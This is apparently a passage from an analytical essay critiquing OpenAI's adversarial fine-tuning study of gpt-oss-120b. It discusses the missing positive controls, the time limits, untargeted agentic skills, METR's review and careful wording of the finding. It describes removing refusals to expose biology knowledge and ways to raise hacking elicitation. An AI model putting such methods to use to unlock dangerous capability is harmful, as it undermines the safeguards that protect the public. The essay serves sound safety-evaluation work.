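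Scores with hints might have been more useful, but OpenAI's two documents give conflicting accounts of them. The study states that all models scored 0% unless they were given hints, while the model card states that no model solved any scenario "unaided or with hints". The model card also describes an easier condition, in which the model receives part of the solution code, but reports no scores for it. Such scores could have shown whether training moved the model any closer to a solution.

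The training tasks were also narrower than the test and easier than the professional challenges. By OpenAI's account, they covered cryptography well but contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. The harness was basic, with a terminal and a browser. Its time limits may have lowered the model's score, since the common failures included misjudging how long a tool could run and wasting time on slow commands. Time limits can change scores considerably. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) reports that public attempts to reproduce the scores of Nemotron-Terminal-32B, another trained agent, came close with 16 times the default time limit but fell short with twice the default.

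### No positive control for hacking

The study has no positive control for hacking, so nobody knows how often its procedure would succeed on a model that could be trained to a much higher level.

The biology work comes closest to a positive control for the fine-tuning procedure. The released gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After training, it scored above the human expert baseline. The procedure therefore uncovered knowledge that refusals had hidden, but this does not show that it can draw out or teach skill in a long hacking task. Even in biology, gpt-oss fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols after training on data made for that purpose.

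The team had first tried malicious fine-tuning on another OpenAI model, o4-mini. That run tested whether the procedure worked mechanically, but it could not serve as a control because nobody had established how good o4-mini could become at hacking.

A developer that keeps copies of its model from before agent training could build a better control than most outsiders can. It could put one of those copies through the same fine-tuning and see how close the result comes to the released model on the hacking challenges. The released model was trained from the same weights, so its level of performance is known to be achievable from them.

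Without a control, readers have to estimate the detection rate themselves. Suppose a reader initially thought there was a 20% chance that the assumed adversary could train gpt-oss-120b to High capability in hacking. Assuming no false successes, the negative result lowers that chance to about 2% if the detection rate is 0.9, but only to 11% if the reader considers every detection rate equally likely.

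### Skills that the training did not target

OpenAI found that most of the remaining failures were not specific to hacking. The model managed its time badly, made tool calls that the software could not parse, ignored hints, and gave up on promising approaches too soon. These are failures of general agentic skill, whereas the extra training consisted of hacking puzzles.

OpenAI does not find this surprising, because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent and a few hundred hacking puzzles were unlikely to add much. But the same observation supports a less reassuring explanation, that the fine-tuning targeted the wrong skill. An outsider who read the same transcripts could train the model on long terminal tasks or write a harness that warns it when time is running out. Turtayev and colleagues raised GPT-4o's score on InterCode-CTF partly by fixing problems of this kind.

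Later results with other models suggest that such training can still help a model that is already a capable agent. In *T1*, the model gained about 20 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and improved from 18.9 to 27.9 on a separate test of longer terminal tasks. A good starting score therefore does not prove that a model has little left to gain. But gpt-oss might not have gained as much, because the model in *T1* may have had more room to improve and OpenAI's training was for a different kind of task.

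OpenAI deliberately left a second gap by not fine-tuning gpt-oss for self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, which its Preparedness Framework also tracks. A model rated High in this area would help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI used several benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, to test both the released model and the version trained not to refuse, and concluded that both clearly fell short. It skipped the fine-tuning because it judged that the model was far from High and that further fine-tuning was unlikely to improve these abilities much.

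That judgement may be right, but it is a prediction, not a negative result. There is no failed run, so the odds formula can't be applied.

An outside fine-tune has since given some weak evidence on the question. In a December 2025 post, *First look*, the coding-agent company Cosine describes how it trained gpt-oss-120b further for an investment bank that needed a model it could run on its own isolated machines. Cosine used synthetic software engineering tasks, including bug fixes that span several files. It reports that the first round raised the model's SWE-Bench Pro score by 20% over the baseline, and it expects further gains from more rounds.

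Cosine gives no absolute scores, so this could mean a rise from 20% to 24%, for example, or from 20% to 40%. The first would be a modest gain that fits OpenAI's expectation fairly well, while the second would mean OpenAI was wrong about how much fine-tuning could add. Cosine also sells this kind of training, and it leaves out the number of examples, the method and the margin of error. OpenAI later estimated that many SWE-Bench Pro tasks are faulty. Neither possibility bears directly on hacking, where OpenAI's result still stands.

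### Why the result does not carry over to a tool-like model

gpt-oss was a trained agent before the study began. OpenAI had trained it with RL methods similar to those it used for o3, and had taught it to browse the web, run Python code and call functions that developers define. Whatever more fine-tuning could add, much of the usual gain had already happened.

A tool-like model has more room to improve through fine-tuning than gpt-oss did. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B improved more when trained on the mixture of datasets in *Agent Data Protocol*. In *LiteCoder-Terminal*, supervised fine-tuning on terminal tasks more than quadrupled the Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores of a 4-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter model. An evaluator who expected a new tool-like model to improve as little as gpt-oss did would probably be wrong.

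A tool-like model can also be harder to train, so copying OpenAI's procedure might fail for a different reason. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares two models that received the same introductory agent training. The one that had learned to reason but had seen no examples of tool use did much worse on most agent benchmarks than the other, a Qwen base model. Adding agent data during pretraining closed much of the gap. In a separate comparison, a model pretrained with agent data also trained more stably under RL and reached a higher level than one pretrained without it.

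Suppose an evaluator trains a tool-like model on 264 challenges with RL alone, as OpenAI mainly did with gpt-oss. If the score stays near zero, the most likely explanation may be an exploration failure, which is unlikely for gpt-oss. This result and OpenAI's would look alike in a summary, but the tool-like model might only need a few hundred demonstrations before RL.

### OpenAI's case for relying on the result

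OpenAI can make a good argument for relying on the study. The assumed adversary has more money and skill than most real ones, and the team used what it calls its most effective RL techniques. Supervised fine-tuning, a different way of choosing actions, and extra attempts all helped little, so the result does not depend on one method. The trained model also remained below o3, which OpenAI had judged well below High. Like a pass mark set well below the dangerous level, this margin means that a somewhat better method would probably still not have produced a High model.

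The comparison with o3 is only as sound as OpenAI's judgement about o3, which is hard for outsiders to check because OpenAI has not published clear criteria for High capability.

METR (2025), which reviewed the study's method before the release, raised this problem. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or the reasons behind them. Readers therefore cannot confirm that OpenAI set the thresholds before seeing the results.

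METR's review improved the study but had a narrow scope. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out five of METR's seven recommendations on elicitation and two of its six on additional tests. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's account before publication. METR made one material edit at OpenAI's request and states that its conclusions did not change. METR was not asked whether better-resourced groups could do more. As an example that OpenAI's threat model leaves out, METR describes a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights.

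OpenAI also lists several limits. The training data was small and covered only some of the relevant skills. The harness was simple, and earlier research had found that systems that track progress and delegate to sub-agents can do better. Specialised hacking software or help from other models might also have raised the scores. More pretraining could have restored knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data. Some tests have margins of error of several points, and most use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task.

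Because of these limits, the true ceiling could be higher than the measured score. Eric Wallace, one of the researchers who ran the study, said publicly that it aimed to estimate "a rough 'upper bound'" on the harm adversaries could do, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The model card describes the hacking scores as probable lower bounds, because better elicitation could raise them substantially. That description is more accurate for the scores themselves. The upper bound is OpenAI's judgement, based on how strong it believed its own attempt to be.

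*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which gives guidance to other developers, treats worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning, like OpenAI's, as a necessary step before an open-weight release. It also lists other changes a user could make, such as merging the model with another, editing its weights directly, or distillation (training a new model on its output). OpenAI's result does not cover these changes because the study did not test them.

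### Wording the finding

A summary such as "gpt-oss cannot be made dangerous at hacking" would go far beyond what the study found. OpenAI trained only the larger model, and used a near-final version instead of the released one. The study tested one team's methods in 2025, not every possible method, and it gave no detection rate.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed the tests, reached the more careful conclusion that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability even after robust fine-tuning with OpenAI's training system. This conclusion is specific about the model and the method, but it depends on an unpublished threshold and doesn't indicate how likely the method was to succeed.

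A reader who has to decide how much weight to give the hacking result needs the model, the assumed budget, the method, the tasks, the detection rate and the date. One sentence can hold them all:

In a study published in August 2025, OpenAI simulated an adversary with a seven-figure compute budget by using its own RL system to train a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b on 264 hacking challenges. The trained model scored below OpenAI o3 on separate professional-level challenges, with 12 attempts at each. OpenAI did not measure how often this procedure detects a capability that a model has.
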